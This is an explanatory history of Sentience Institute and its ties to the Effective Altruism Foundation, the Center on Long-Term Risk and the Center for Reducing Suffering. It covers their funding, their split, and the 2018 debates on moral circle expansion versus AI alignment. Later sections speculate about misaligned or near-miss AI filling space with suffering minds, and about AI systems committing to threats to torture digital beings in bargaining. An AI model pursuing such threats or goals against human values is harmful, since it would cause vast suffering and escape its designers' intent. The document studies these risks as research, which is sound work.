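# Sentience Institute and its ties to Sentience Politics, the Effective Altruism Foundation and suffering-risk research

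## 2013 to 2017: Sentience Politics inside the Effective Altruism Foundation, and the split

Sentience Institute (SI) is a small American think tank that studies how people come to give moral consideration to animals and digital minds. Jacy Reese and Kelly Witwicki (now Jacy Reese Anthis and Kelly Anthis) founded it in June 2017. Both came from Sentience Politics, an animal-advocacy project of a Swiss charity called the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). The EAF also ran the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which took the name Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020 and works on the danger that advanced AI will cause suffering on a vast scale. Another research group, the Center for Reducing Suffering, grew out of the same circle in 2020. SI and the suffering-risk researchers therefore share an origin, as well as a worry that the future could hold enormous numbers of suffering beings whom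 nobody with power cares about.

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many people in the movement accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, or very greatly, in deciding what to do. Sentience is the capacity for conscious experience, including pleasure and suffering. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, and whether such a mind could be sentient is an open question. Moral circle expansion means bringing more kinds of beings into the group whose interests people take into account.

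*The case for suffering-focused ethics* (Gloor, 2016) uses "suffering-focused ethics" as an umbrella term for moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Most of these views are pluralistic, meaning that other things can matter too. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a possible event that would cause far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far.

### Two associations in Basel

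The Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF) projects began before the foundation existed, under two associations in Basel: GBS Switzerland, a local chapter of the German Giordano Bruno Foundation, and Effective Altruism Switzerland. The two shared staff and projects, partly because Effective Altruism Switzerland got its tax-deductible status slightly earlier, so it received some large early donations and issued some of the employment contracts. According to the EAF's transparency page, GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to the foundation in November 2015, and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved a month later. The foundation's charter set it the purpose of improving the lives of "as many sentient beings as extensively as possible", which allowed work on poverty, animals and new technologies. The EAF worked on that basis until it closed in 2025.

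The Foundational Research Institute started in July 2013 with no money. Volunteers did all the work that year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, and spending in 2014 was only $28,422. Brian Tomasik, an American software engineer who then worked on Microsoft's search engine, shaped the institute's outlook more than anyone else. On 11 July 2013 he opened a Facebook poll to name a new institute for research on future suffering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, and in October he left Microsoft to do research.

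By then Tomasik had been publishing essays online for seven years. His site began in 2006 as a collection of essays on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, and was renamed "Essays on Reducing Suffering" in 2008. Its *History of this website* gives two reasons for the change: Tomasik no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism, and the word "utilitarianism" put many people off, whereas almost everyone supports reducing suffering. Both the focus on suffering and the wish for broad appeal are recognisable in FRI. In 2015, FRI advertised in the *Working at EA Organizations series* for a researcher to work on AI trajectories, technological forecasting and other far-future questions, all "with the aim of reducing future suffering". Applicants were to contact Tomasik or Lukas Gloor.

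That advertisement called FRI the EAF's "sister-organization". Volunteers had founded FRI, and the two Basel associations were running it by 2015. The EAF later simplified this history, writing that it had founded FRI itself.

### What Sentience Politics did

The EAF dated the launch of Sentience Politics to 2014 in its announcement of the split, but to 2013 on its projects page. Its accounts also list about a quarter of its 2013 spending under that name. The work probably began in 2013 and took a more definite shape the next year.

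Sentience Politics described itself as an anti-speciesist think tank, meaning that it opposed giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. It took effective altruism as its guiding philosophy but framed the movement's question as how to use limited resources "to reduce as much suffering as possible". Its work consisted of political initiatives, movement-building and research.

The political work relied on Swiss direct democracy, in which citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote. Sentience Politics launched initiatives for "sustainable nutrition" in Zurich, Basel, Lucerne and a district of Berlin, and one for basic rights for primates in the canton of Basel-City. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's projects page, 60 per cent of voters in Zurich and Lucerne approved a counterproposal to the nutrition initiatives, 67 per cent in Basel voted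 no, and the Berlin district adopted a weakened version without a vote.

Movement-building meant spreading ideas about effective thinking and donating among animal advocates, on the theory that a lack of money was holding back the whole movement. The EAF also organised a Sentience Conference in Berlin in 2016.

Sentience Politics' research agenda extended well beyond advocacy. A reader who commented on SI's launch post in 2017 remembered the agenda as containing questions about "sentience as a phenomenon itself", and the project's work fits that memory. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *My research on Sentience Politics & metablogging* (2017) links to two summaries that the blogger wrote for Sentience Politics, one on how many wild animals there are and one on which invertebrates feel pain. Sentience Politics was also planning a catalogue of the scientific evidence for sentience in animals. Animal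 Charity Evaluators, an American group that assesses animal charities, had begun a similar project but paused it after learning of the overlap in autumn 2016. It gave Sentience Politics the material it had collected and expected a finished catalogue within a year or so.

People who want to help animals have reason to count insects and study what they feel, because the answers can change which animals they choose to help. Animal Charity Evaluators gave an example using an estimate of 10^18 to 10^19 living "bugs", a group that includes insects and earthworms. If one bug matters a millionth as much as a standard farmed animal such as a chicken or a pig, all bugs together matter 42 to 416 times as much as all the chickens, turkeys, cows and pigs on farms. If one bug matters a billionth as much, those farmed animals matter 2.4 to 24 times as much as the bugs. Nobody knows the correct weight to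 within a factor of a thousand.

The agenda's connection to digital minds is less clear, and none of these pieces discusses them. Reese's impression was that the agenda covered most questions relevant to reducing suffering but left out some that FRI had already prioritized. He did not say which questions it left out, but those about suffering in future computers would have fallen more naturally to FRI.

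FRI's share of the budget was also growing relative to that of Sentience Politics. In 2015 Sentience Politics spent 112,431 Swiss francs and FRI spent 72,261. In 2016 the EAF received 877,918 francs in unrestricted donations. Its board gave about half of this (438,622 francs) to FRI for research on future suffering and about a tenth (90,630 francs) to Sentience Politics for its political work on animals. Donors who earmarked their gifts gave more to Sentience Politics (134,687 francs) than to FRI (52,394 francs). The board said it had considered donors' preferences and each project's room for more funding as well as effectiveness, so its allocations are an imperfect measure of its priorities.

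### The split

The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Update on the future of Sentience Politics* gave a general reason for the split and did not mention the budget. After a strategic review, the foundation had concluded that political initiatives and research on animal advocacy would do best in separate organisations.

The campaigners kept the name Sentience Politics for an independent organization devoted to campaigns in Switzerland. Meret Schneider and Sophie Kwass became its co-directors, Jonas Vollmer and Tobias Pulver sat on its board, and the EAF continued to provide operational support.

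Witwicki and Reese took the research on advocacy to their new institute. Witwicki, who had been director of communications at Sentience Politics, became executive director. Reese, who had been a senior fellow there, became research director. Before joining Sentience Politics, he had been a researcher and board chair at Animal Charity Evaluators. Tomasik had sat on that board from 2012 to 2015, according to EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik* page, so the two circles had some contact before the EAF connected them.

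The EAF gave SI a seed grant of $60,000, enough to cover its initial costs and all expenses through December 2017. SI did not yet have 501(c)(3) status, which makes donations to an American charity tax-deductible. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, therefore acted as its fiscal sponsor and collected donations for it through a special fund. The founders wanted another $23,000 before interviewing for a third staff member.

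Ozy Brennan and Persis Eskander continued the research on wild animals under the EAF rather than at either organisation. In 2019 the project merged with Utility Farm to form the Wild Animal Initiative.

SI inherited its founders, its first money and a concern for all sentient beings. The EAF later described it as the spun-off research division of Sentience Politics, which overstates the continuity. Neither founder had worked at Sentience Politics when it wrote its research agenda, one of them had run communications, and the wild-animal researchers stayed behind. Neither organisation's announced plans included the catalogue of evidence on sentience, for which Animal Charity Evaluators had stopped its own work.

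### A narrower agenda

In its launch post, Sentience Institute hoped for a society that fully considers the interests of all sentient beings, whatever their "sex, race, species, substrate, location, or any other characteristic". Substrate is the material a mind runs on, so the mission included digital minds from the start. SI would begin its work with farmed animals rather than digital minds, and study which strategies make people and governments care more about these animals.

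SI planned to use social science methods, namely randomised controlled trials, reviews of research on subjects such as anti-smoking campaigns and voter turnout, and case studies of social movements such as British anti-slavery and environmentalism. It first completed a summary of the evidence on disputed questions in animal advocacy, such as whether confrontation works and whether to ask people to go vegan or just eat less meat. By early 2018 SI had added case studies of British anti-slavery and nuclear power, and a poll in which 47 per cent of American adults agreed with a ban on slaughterhouses.

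The commenter who remembered the old agenda asked why SI had dropped its questions about sentience. Reese replied that he thought the old agenda reflected the EAF's "tendency to keep doors open" and its taste for foundational questions. Several leaders in advocacy and effective altruism had advised the founders to choose a narrow focus. The founders also wanted questions they could make progress on soon, so that they would quickly find out whether their research was any good. The old list also called for staff with very different kinds of expertise, whereas someone who has studied one social movement can use much of that knowledge to study the next.

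Reese's remaining reason was that neither animal advocates nor people working on the far future had adopted moral circle expansion, although people in effective altruism had often discussed it and the broader idea of spreading values. He called the idea "kind of homeless". He expected SI to keep working on moral circle expansion in the long term, but said its focus on farming could change within a few years.

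Reese also disliked armchair research and told another commenter that every project on SI's agenda involved real-world data. His biggest worry was that important decision-makers would not properly consider the results, and his second was that the questions would be too hard to answer at a reasonable cost.

These reasons are sensible for a new organisation with two employees, but they assume agreement about which beings are sentient. A group can study how to win concern for chickens without first settling what sentience is, because hardly anyone in the field doubted that chickens are sentient. The staff of Animal Charity Evaluators agreed on little else in the philosophy of mind, but they agreed that commonly farmed animals are probably sentient on any of the leading theories. There was no such agreement about computers, so an institute that turned to digital minds would face the old agenda's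 questions again.

### Why not digital minds first

Reese and Witwicki considered founding SI with a focus on digital sentience. Reese discussed this in February 2018 with Gregory Lewis, an SI donor who doubted that work on farmed animals was a good way to prevent a dystopia created by AI. Reese partly agreed, and said he thought advocacy aimed directly at digital sentience was one of the better alternatives to farmed-animal advocacy. A big reason the founders decided against it was that they thought a new nonprofit for digital sentience would struggle to make progress, while the prospect of meat grown from cells without slaughter had made the farmed-animal field unusually lively.

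Reese's second argument was that farming resembles the bad far future he feared, since both involve vast numbers of sentient beings whom most of society ignores. On this view, campaigns for chickens were a kind of practice for helping such beings in the future. Reese said the focus on farmed animals was right for SI "at least for the next year or two".

One founder gave this account about eight months after the launch, and it may be neater than the original discussion. But it matches what Reese wrote in June 2017, when he already called the farming focus provisional. Neither account suggests that the founders thought digital minds mattered less.

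Sentience Politics, meanwhile, put its effort into the Swiss national initiative to ban factory farming, a goal it had held since its launch. On 25 September 2022, 62.9 per cent of voters rejected the ban.

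## 2018: The argument over moral circle expansion, AI alignment and suffering risks

In early 2018, each side of the split published a long essay on how to improve the far future. Lukas Gloor of FRI published *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* in January (last updated July 2021). Reese followed in February with *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (Anthis, 2018), which SI now lists under his later surname. Lewis, the SI donor, had promised the institute $1,000 if the essay was published. Tomasik commented on a draft, as did Tobias Baumann, who wrote for FRI's blog, and Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics.

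### How digital minds might come to suffer

Both essays start from the possibility that humans or their machines will spread through space and run computations on an enormous scale. Gloor expected this even of an AI with goals unrelated to human values, because more matter and energy help with almost any goal. If some of those computations can feel, the number of sentient beings could be astronomical. Gloor argued that with so much at stake, even a probability of 5 per cent or less that programs can feel would matter a great deal.

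The most mundane way digital beings might come to suffer is through work. Reese imagined a sophisticated, sentient program that mines asteroids but has no face to show its feelings. Gloor wrote of "sentient subroutines", parts of a larger system such as robot overseers, robot scientists or smaller agents inside a big AI. Such workers might suffer because suffering is useful. It may accompany powerful ways of learning, and an AI that gave it no weight would accept any amount of it for the slightest gain. Reese added that punishment might motivate workers more than reward, as it seems to have done in evolution, but he was very unsure whether this would hold for digital beings and thought it might be a fluke of life on Earth.

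Simulations could contain suffering minds too. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might simulate evolutionary history for research, including its predation and disease. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls harming sentient beings inside such a system "mind crime". Reese thought powerful beings might also want simulated safaris, war games, or stories of good triumphing over evil, which need victims. These beings could tell themselves that the characters did not really feel anything.

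Threats are different because they depend on the target caring about what is threatened. One power could threaten to create and torture beings that its rival cares about. Gloor worried that an AI without human values could demand resources from a competing AI that had them, and threaten to do whatever humans find worst.

Except in cases of threats or sadism, the suffering in these scenarios can result from indifference alone, as it does on factory farms. Reese expected the powerful beings of the far future to care about whatever then resembles elephants and chimpanzees, but he worried about beings with small, unfamiliar minds.

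The evidence for all this is thin, and Reese said that his views were mostly intuitions. Gloor's defence was that there are many routes to vast suffering, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. That argument works best when the events are independent. Here, every route requires both computers that can feel and a civilisation that runs them in huge numbers, so if either condition fails, none of the routes is possible.

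### Reese's case for changing values

Tomasik (2013) had made an earlier version of the argument in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*. He had mixed feelings about preventing extinction, because colonising space might cause astronomical suffering. But he argued that even someone who welcomed human survival should prefer to spread the desire for "utilitronium", meaning matter arranged to produce as much well-being as possible. Few people were working on that, and values seemed easier to change than the odds of extinction.

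Reese compared moral circle expansion with AI alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. He chose alignment for the comparison because it was probably effective altruists' favourite way of reducing extinction risk. His first premise was that the far future has an expected value close to zero, meaning that the good and bad possibilities roughly cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. He estimated a 5 to 30 per cent chance that the moral circle fails to reach all sentient beings, but said this was a very intuitive guess that he was not prepared to justify.

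Those odds alone do not bring the expected value of the future down to zero. If there is a 30 per cent chance that moral circle expansion fails, and all other futures are equally good, the expected value is zero only if failure is about 2.3 times as bad as success is good. If the chance is 5 per cent, failure has to be 19 times as bad. Reese did think that the worst dystopia possible with a given amount of energy would be far worse than the best utopia would be good. He took the lives of wild animals, which seem to hold more suffering than happiness, as a hint of what to expect. The premise therefore depends heavily on a guess about extremes that nobody has experienced.

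Brauner and Grosse-Holz reached the opposite conclusion in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They expected the values of future people to follow, on average, what people today would want after careful thought, including the welfare of sentient beings. They also pointed out that without humans, aliens, a later animal civilisation or an uncontrolled AI might colonise the universe instead, and might do worse.

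80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in effective altruism, gave pessimists another reply. It argued that humanity should survive and keep its options open, since later generations will have more time to study whether to expand. Reese answered that survival keeps the bad options open as well, so the argument assumes optimism about what people will choose. Gloor rejected it for a related reason. He argued that if wise and careful altruists end up in control, they will already have avoided most bad futures. The suffering he feared lies mainly in futures where such people never get control, and keeping options open is worth little in those futures.

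Reese also argued that changing values could improve the outcome more than preventing extinction could. If the best future is worth +V, the worst −V and an empty universe zero, preventing extinction can gain at most V, by moving the outcome from zero to +V, while changing values can gain 2V, by moving it from −V to +V. Reese thought this only weakly supported his position, because a factor of two is small when projects often differ by a factor of ten or a thousand. The result also depends on arbitrary choices about what to compare. An unaligned AI might fill the universe with suffering workers instead of leaving it empty, in which case alignment could also shift the outcome by 2V.

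The near-zero premise does much more of the work. Suppose the average future is worth 0.01V. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point then gains 0.0001V. Moving a tenth of a percentage point of probability from the worst future to the best gains 0.002V, which is twenty times as much. If the average future is worth 0.5V, the same cut in extinction risk gains 0.005V and comes out ahead. (The symmetrical range is also an odd fit with Reese's other views. If the worst future is far worse than the best is good, changing values can shift the outcome by much more than 2V.)

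His second main premise was that moral circle expansion was more neglected than AI alignment. The two fields had similar budgets when counted broadly. Animal Charity Evaluators and its top-rated charities had a combined budget of around $7.5 million in 2016, and the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total spending on alignment that year at around $6.6 million. Reese relied more on a narrower count of groups that aimed to widen the moral circle for the sake of the far future. He knew of only one, his own, while alignment had several groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and parts of DeepMind and OpenAI. He expected the imbalance to last because alignment, unlike concern for minds very different from our own, serves humanity's self-interest.

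Some people thought that work on values could wait until after a safe AI arrived. Reese disagreed because of lock-in, the possibility that values become very hard to change. The designers of a powerful AI might fix its goals permanently, or humanity might send out colony ships too fast for later changes in values to reach them.

Reese conceded that technical research is probably easier than social change, and called this the best argument for alignment. He also thought bias was a serious problem on both sides. Vegans and people who grew up with pets might lean towards his view, and people who dreamed of saving the world with brilliant research might lean towards alignment. He had first favoured AI work, but changed his mind after asking how far speciesism and his friends' opinions had influenced him.

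Reese stated openly that his comparison left out AI work aimed directly at s-risks, such as making it less likely that an unaligned AI causes astronomical suffering. He found such work interesting but was unsure whether anyone could make progress on it. He therefore argued against the alignment work that most effective altruists favoured, but did not assess the kind that interested FRI most.

### Gloor's case for safer failures

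Reese's pessimism came mainly from his forecasts. He largely agreed with the optimists about how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Gloor started from values and asked what follows for people with "downside-focused" views, under which the main priority in practice is making bad things less likely. He thought a view would qualify if, for example, it treated reducing extreme suffering as a hundred or a thousand times as important as creating the best happiness.

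Suppose that in 10 per cent of futures life on Earth carries on as it is now, and in another 10 per cent humanity's descendants colonise space and fill it with suffering. One project would turn all the futures of the first kind into a paradise on Earth. Another would reduce the chance of the second kind by one percentage point. For someone who wants to reduce suffering, the second project is vastly better, because all the suffering on one planet is tiny compared with the suffering in a colonised universe.

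Preventing extinction looks unpromising from this standpoint, since without humans there would probably be no space colonisation and no suffering on that scale. But Gloor noted that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might leave survivors who rebuild with worse values and politics. He estimated an 80 to 93 per cent chance that such a catastrophe would only delay space colonisation, and concluded that preventing them all would make colonisation 10 to 20 per cent more likely. That figure is too high unless a catastrophe would otherwise be certain. He tentatively judged that the higher chance of colonisation outweighs the gain in stability, so preventing these catastrophes is unpromising on downside-focused views and might do harm.

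He was firm that people with such views should not increase extinction risk, because most people want humanity to survive and he saw respecting other people's goals as part of morality. He recommended looking for projects that both sides can support.

AI alignment could prevent much of the suffering that Gloor feared. Nuclear war would set technology back, but a misaligned superintelligence would probably go on to colonise space and run whatever subroutines and simulations its goals required. An AI that cared about suffering would run fewer or coarser simulations, and would accept slightly less efficient workers if they were happier.

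It could also go wrong through a near miss, in which the AI's goals end up slightly different from human values. An AI meant to create as many happy minds as possible might misunderstand happiness and create vast numbers of suffering minds instead. Or its designers might build in a definition of suffering that leaves out insect-like digital minds. An AI with random goals would ignore those minds too, but it would have less reason to create them than an AI with roughly human values, which would create more sentient life because humans value it. Gloor thought most mistakes would cause about as much suffering as ordinary misalignment, but he worried about the few that might cause far more.

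He advised favouring methods that fail safely. Early systems should accept correction from people and not try to capture human values in full, and a limited AI that prevents arms races might allow time for the rest. He rated alignment as roughly neutral or slightly positive when researchers give little thought to the worst failures, and strongly positive when they take care to avoid them. Opinion around FRI varied on this. Reese cited an analysis by Tomasik that weakly suggested an aligned AI would lead to more suffering than an unaligned one.

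### Would wider concern reach the machines?

Lewis raised two objections in the comments under Reese's essay. The first was that moral circle expansion is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to go well. Designers who care nothing for animals might still build an AI that learns values without copying their mistakes, while those who care about every sentient being might be selfish or unreflective in other ways, or might fail because of an arms race or a technical error. Lewis wrote that ranking moral circle expansion beside AI safety would require a doctrine of "AI immaculate conception", in which only people free from sin can create an AI that does not err.

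His second objection was that animal advocacy is poorly targeted for this purpose. If the attitude of AI developers is what matters, he argued, "Start a petting zoo at Deepmind" looks like a better plan than abolishing factory farming.

Reese said that the objections made sense and that he had little to add to his essay. He still preferred to focus on farmed animals for the reasons behind SI's launch, and he expected direct outreach to AI researchers to seem aggressive and cause a backlash. He also thought it would be hard to move one profession's views far from those of the society around it. Yet in a note in his essay, he leaned towards Lewis's view, calling "fairly compelling" the idea that advocates should concentrate on the people who will make decisions about AI and talk more about digital sentience.

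A later commenter found a better answer to the first objection in *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell proposes AI that satisfies human preferences, so that animals count only as far as humans care about them. If developers follow that plan, the public's attitudes matter after all.

Much then depends on whether moral reflection would widen the circle anyway. Some alignment researchers hoped to build an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. One commenter, Ben West, doubted that such an AI would leave sentient beings out if good arguments could persuade its creators to include them. Reese replied that hardly anyone opposes a wide circle, but this does not mean anyone will build one into an AI. He thought the outcome of reflection could depend heavily on the values people start with.

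Another commenter suggested designing a process that reaches a wide moral circle from any starting point, and treating failure to do so as a bug. Gloor thought there was an unavoidable trade-off, because the more firmly a process guarantees a particular result, the more likely it is to override the goals of some of the people who enter it. Reese deferred to Gloor and Tomasik on this point.

Tomasik doubted that reflection makes people's views converge at all. He and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had both thought about consciousness in depth and seemed to share the same view of what it is, yet they held almost opposite views on how many beings matter morally. Their disagreement is only one example, but it is weak evidence against the expectation that careful thought will settle the question.

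Another argument in the thread was that a wide moral circle need not be popular to influence policy. If a tenth of future people cared about digital minds, they could trade with everyone else, and in a rich civilisation the concessions they wanted would require little sacrifice. Tomasik answered that going from 10 to 100 per cent support could still change policy substantially, depending on how much sacrifice the concessions required and how much the minority cared. For the strangest minds, he thought an increase in support from 1 to 10 per cent might matter.

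### Is spreading values uncooperative?

In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that changing society's long-term values was probably not feasible, and would not be particularly desirable even if it were. Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* summarizes the central worry that each group promoting its values prompts others to promote theirs, leaving nothing changed.

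Reese replied that few people oppose moral circle expansion. Nobody had ever told him, "But I like to keep my moral circle small!" He thought most people's narrow concern was a casual habit they did not mind losing. He also noted that some people oppose alignment work, so it is not perfectly cooperative either. He admitted that including insects and simple computer programs would meet more resistance, which weakens his reply for digital minds.

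A commenter argued that Christians, libertarians and nationalists could each use the lock-in argument to say that they must spread their values now, before AI fixes everyone's values permanently. Reese largely accepted the comparison, though he thought that moral circle expansion competes in a narrower space than values as a whole. Baumann replied more convincingly that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, so one group's gain need not be another's loss, and that advocacy offering real arguments helps people reflect whatever they end up believing. He remained agnostic about whether advocacy is better than direct work on technology, and suggested combining the two by shaping the values of the people who build it.

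### Vinding's objection

Vinding's *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* (2018) developed a warning from Tomasik. People who care about wild animals usually want to preserve their habitats, despite the suffering there. Similarly, people who care about digital minds might want to create as many happy ones as possible, and accept a greater risk of suffering in order to colonise space.

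Vinding used an example to show how much suffering a seemingly strict moral rule can permit. In a future with 10^30 beings who each live for a hundred years, a rule that allows one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness would allow more than 10^28 years of the worst suffering. A rule 10^15 times as strict would still allow more than 10,000 billion years of it.

This objection is about how many beings come to exist, but a wider circle also affects how they live. Baumann argued that even a little concern can prevent much suffering. People care little about farmed animals, yet stunning before slaughter and basic welfare laws prevent a large part of the suffering that would otherwise occur. Some concern for digital workers might do the same, and would help most where they would exist anyway because somebody wanted cheap labour. Vinding himself called the chance that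 a narrower circle would mean less suffering for the excluded beings "seemingly low yet still significant". He still thought widening the circle was quite beneficial in expectation, but he was less confident in it than in spreading suffering-focused values. He thought it best to do both, because a deep concern for suffering does little for the beings it leaves out.

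## 2020 and 2021: the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Center for Reducing Suffering and a shared longtermism

By the end of 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation, which had once housed Sentience Politics, was focused mainly on s-risks from AI. It had moved its headquarters from Berlin to London. It budgeted $994,000 for 2020 and planned to build a community of s-risk researchers that year.

On 6 March 2020 FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and only the legal entities kept the EAF's name. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that "Foundational Research Institute" had sounded grandiose for such a small group, and that people confused the EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The staff started with more than 600 ideas for a name. They left out the word "suffering" because academics tended to associate it with direct charity or activism, though Tomasik had put "reducing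 suffering" in the name of his website for its broad appeal.

The group was also moving away from the kind of work SI did. After feedback from others in effective altruism, the EAF had decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on s-risks, which it considered more pressing anyway. It still thought that whether and how to advocate rights for digital minds was a very important question to study, but left it out of its main research agenda.

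### How bargaining between AI systems could cause suffering

That agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in December 2019. Its main author was Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics who became the Center on Long-Term Risk's research director. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The center thought s-risks could come from malice, accident or conflict, and considered conflict among the most important and neglected sources. In particular, it thought threats against altruistic values might be one of the largest sources of expected suffering.

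Fighting is wasteful, so two rational parties should usually prefer a deal. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second. Drawing lots with the same odds is worth 60 and 40, so both would gain from it. Countries fight anyway, and the agenda gives two explanations from the study of war. Each side may hide or exaggerate its strength, so that they cannot agree on the odds, or it may be that neither can trust the other to honour the result.

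AI systems could face the same problems with far more at stake. They might also be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot, for example by rewriting their own code and letting others inspect it. This would make both their promises and their threats more believable. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if both do it, they crash. Similarly, one AI might commit itself to a threat while another commits itself to never giving in.

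If the first AI had threatened to torture digital minds, those minds would suffer even though neither AI was cruel, because the first had bound itself to carry out the threat.

Baumann had proposed a partial remedy called surrogate goals, which he explained in *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on moral circle expansion*, a 2021 episode of Sentience Institute's podcast. An AI would be given a silly goal alongside its real ones, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere 42 centimetres across. Its enemies would then threaten to make spheres rather than threaten to do something terrible. The host, SI researcher Jamie Harris, pointed out that the AI might start hoarding platinum. Baumann was not sure the idea would work, and it would not stop the AI from losing resources to blackmail.

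A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, agreed that conflict and threats were the most plausible route to the worst s-risks, because an AI that is indifferent to people has no reason to prefer their suffering to their absence. But the reviewer recommended the agenda mainly to people for whom s-risks far outweigh every other risk. Another commenter replied that indifference could be enough, because an intergalactic civilisation that spent 0.01 per cent of its resources on nature simulations or realistic video games whose characters can suffer would cause more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

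SI's strategy aimed to reduce indifference. More concern for digital minds should make people less willing to run such programs, but it also gives blackmailers more leverage. How well CLR's and SI's priorities support each other therefore depends partly on whether indifference or blackmail is the greater danger, and nobody had good evidence on that.

### An agreement on how to write about the future

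Until 2018, people who worked on s-risks collaborated little with those who worked on existential risks (risks of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential). The EAF thought its research had received less attention as a result. In 2019 it worked with Nick Beckstead, a grantmaker at the large funder Open Philanthropy, on two matching sets of guidelines for writers.

*EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, by Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), was meant above all to keep readers from concluding that they should cause human extinction. It advised writers to discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". Writers who did discuss such questions were to include some of the best arguments against their own position and to use vivid descriptions of suffering sparingly. Honesty took priority over cooperation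 if the two conflicted.

Under the other set, Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), writers were to acknowledge that the future might contain great suffering even if humanity survives, and to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject. One such assumption was that future lives will go well on average. Another was that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist at all. This second assumption belongs to population ethics, the study of how good or bad it is for additional beings to exist. Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism endorsed these guidelines, as did the philosophers Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. The two sides had agreed on how to write about population ethics while still disagreeing about the right answer.

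The bargain was somewhat lopsided, because the EAF asked its own side to say less about one of its possible conclusions, while Beckstead mainly asked the other side to disclose its assumptions and mention more risks. In July 2019 Open Philanthropy granted the EAF $1 million over two years. It said it had felt ambivalent about the foundation's work, and that a major purpose of the grant was to encourage more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share.

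The philosopher Knutsson (2019), who had worked at FRI, accused both organisations of using private guidelines and funding to suppress pessimistic views. He asked them whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, and neither answered the question. But the EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example. So the guidelines probably helped secure the grant, but it is unknown whether Open Philanthropy required them. The EAF published both sets of guidelines in December and admitted it should have done so sooner.

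### The Center for Reducing Suffering

Baumann and Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020. In *AMA*, a question session held that September, Baumann (2020) traced his outlook to the German-speaking effective altruists around the EAF and FRI, where he had met arguments for suffering-focused ethics "from the start". He said that no single argument had persuaded him and that he did not really know why the view appealed to him.

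CRS kept developing and defending suffering-focused ethics, which CLR no longer did much. It also took a broader approach to s-risks. In Sentience Institute's *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on global priorities research* (2021), a second podcast episode, Baumann said nobody knows in detail which dangers will matter most. He therefore preferred to address conditions that could make many s-risks more likely, such as political polarisation and weak law enforcement. He also wanted to build a thoughtful community that could act once the dangers were clearer. He thought having two groups reduced the risk of an "intellectual monoculture".

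Politics mattered to Baumann because advocates for powerless beings need a public that will listen. In a badly polarised society, he said, most people might dismiss these advocates on principle. Vinding was writing a book on the subject.

Malevolent leaders were another concern. Baumann and David Althaus of CLR had studied how to keep people like Hitler and Stalin from gaining power. One of their ideas was a personality test that candidates cannot fake. Existing questionnaires don't work for this, because someone who has killed an animal and wants to be president will deny it. CLR made malevolence its second focus area for 2021, after conflict, so the two groups' interests overlapped considerably.

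Baumann preferred broad work partly because of his doubts about AI. In June 2021 he was sceptical that transformative AI would arrive soon as a single decisive event, and he did not think the language model GPT-3 was much of a step towards general intelligence. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which strengthens the case for CLR's narrower focus.

CLR also had an advantage in funding. Baumann said that large funders would support research on cooperative AI but were less keen on work that openly endorsed a suffering-focused view. He recommended both organisations to donors.

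### Values and forecasts

At the question session, someone asked whether longtermists who prioritise s-risks differ from the others mainly in their values or in their beliefs about the future. Baumann answered with two ratios suggested by Althaus. The "N-ratio" is the weight a person gives to suffering relative to happiness. The "E-ratio" is the amount of happiness the person expects for each unit of suffering. Let H be expected happiness, S expected suffering and N the moral weight on suffering. The net value of the future is then

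H − N × S

and it is negative whenever N is greater than H/S.

A future with 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering has an H/S of 100. It is worth 990 to someone who weighs the two equally, but 1,000 − 5,000, or −4,000, to someone who gives suffering 500 times the weight. A future with 80 units of happiness and 100 of suffering is worth −20 even to someone who weighs them equally.

In his 2018 essay, Reese was close to the second case. He gave suffering roughly ordinary weight, but his forecast was so pessimistic that he put the value of the future near zero. The suffering-focused researchers resembled the first case because, according to Vollmer and colleagues, most of them expected the long-term future to be very positive.

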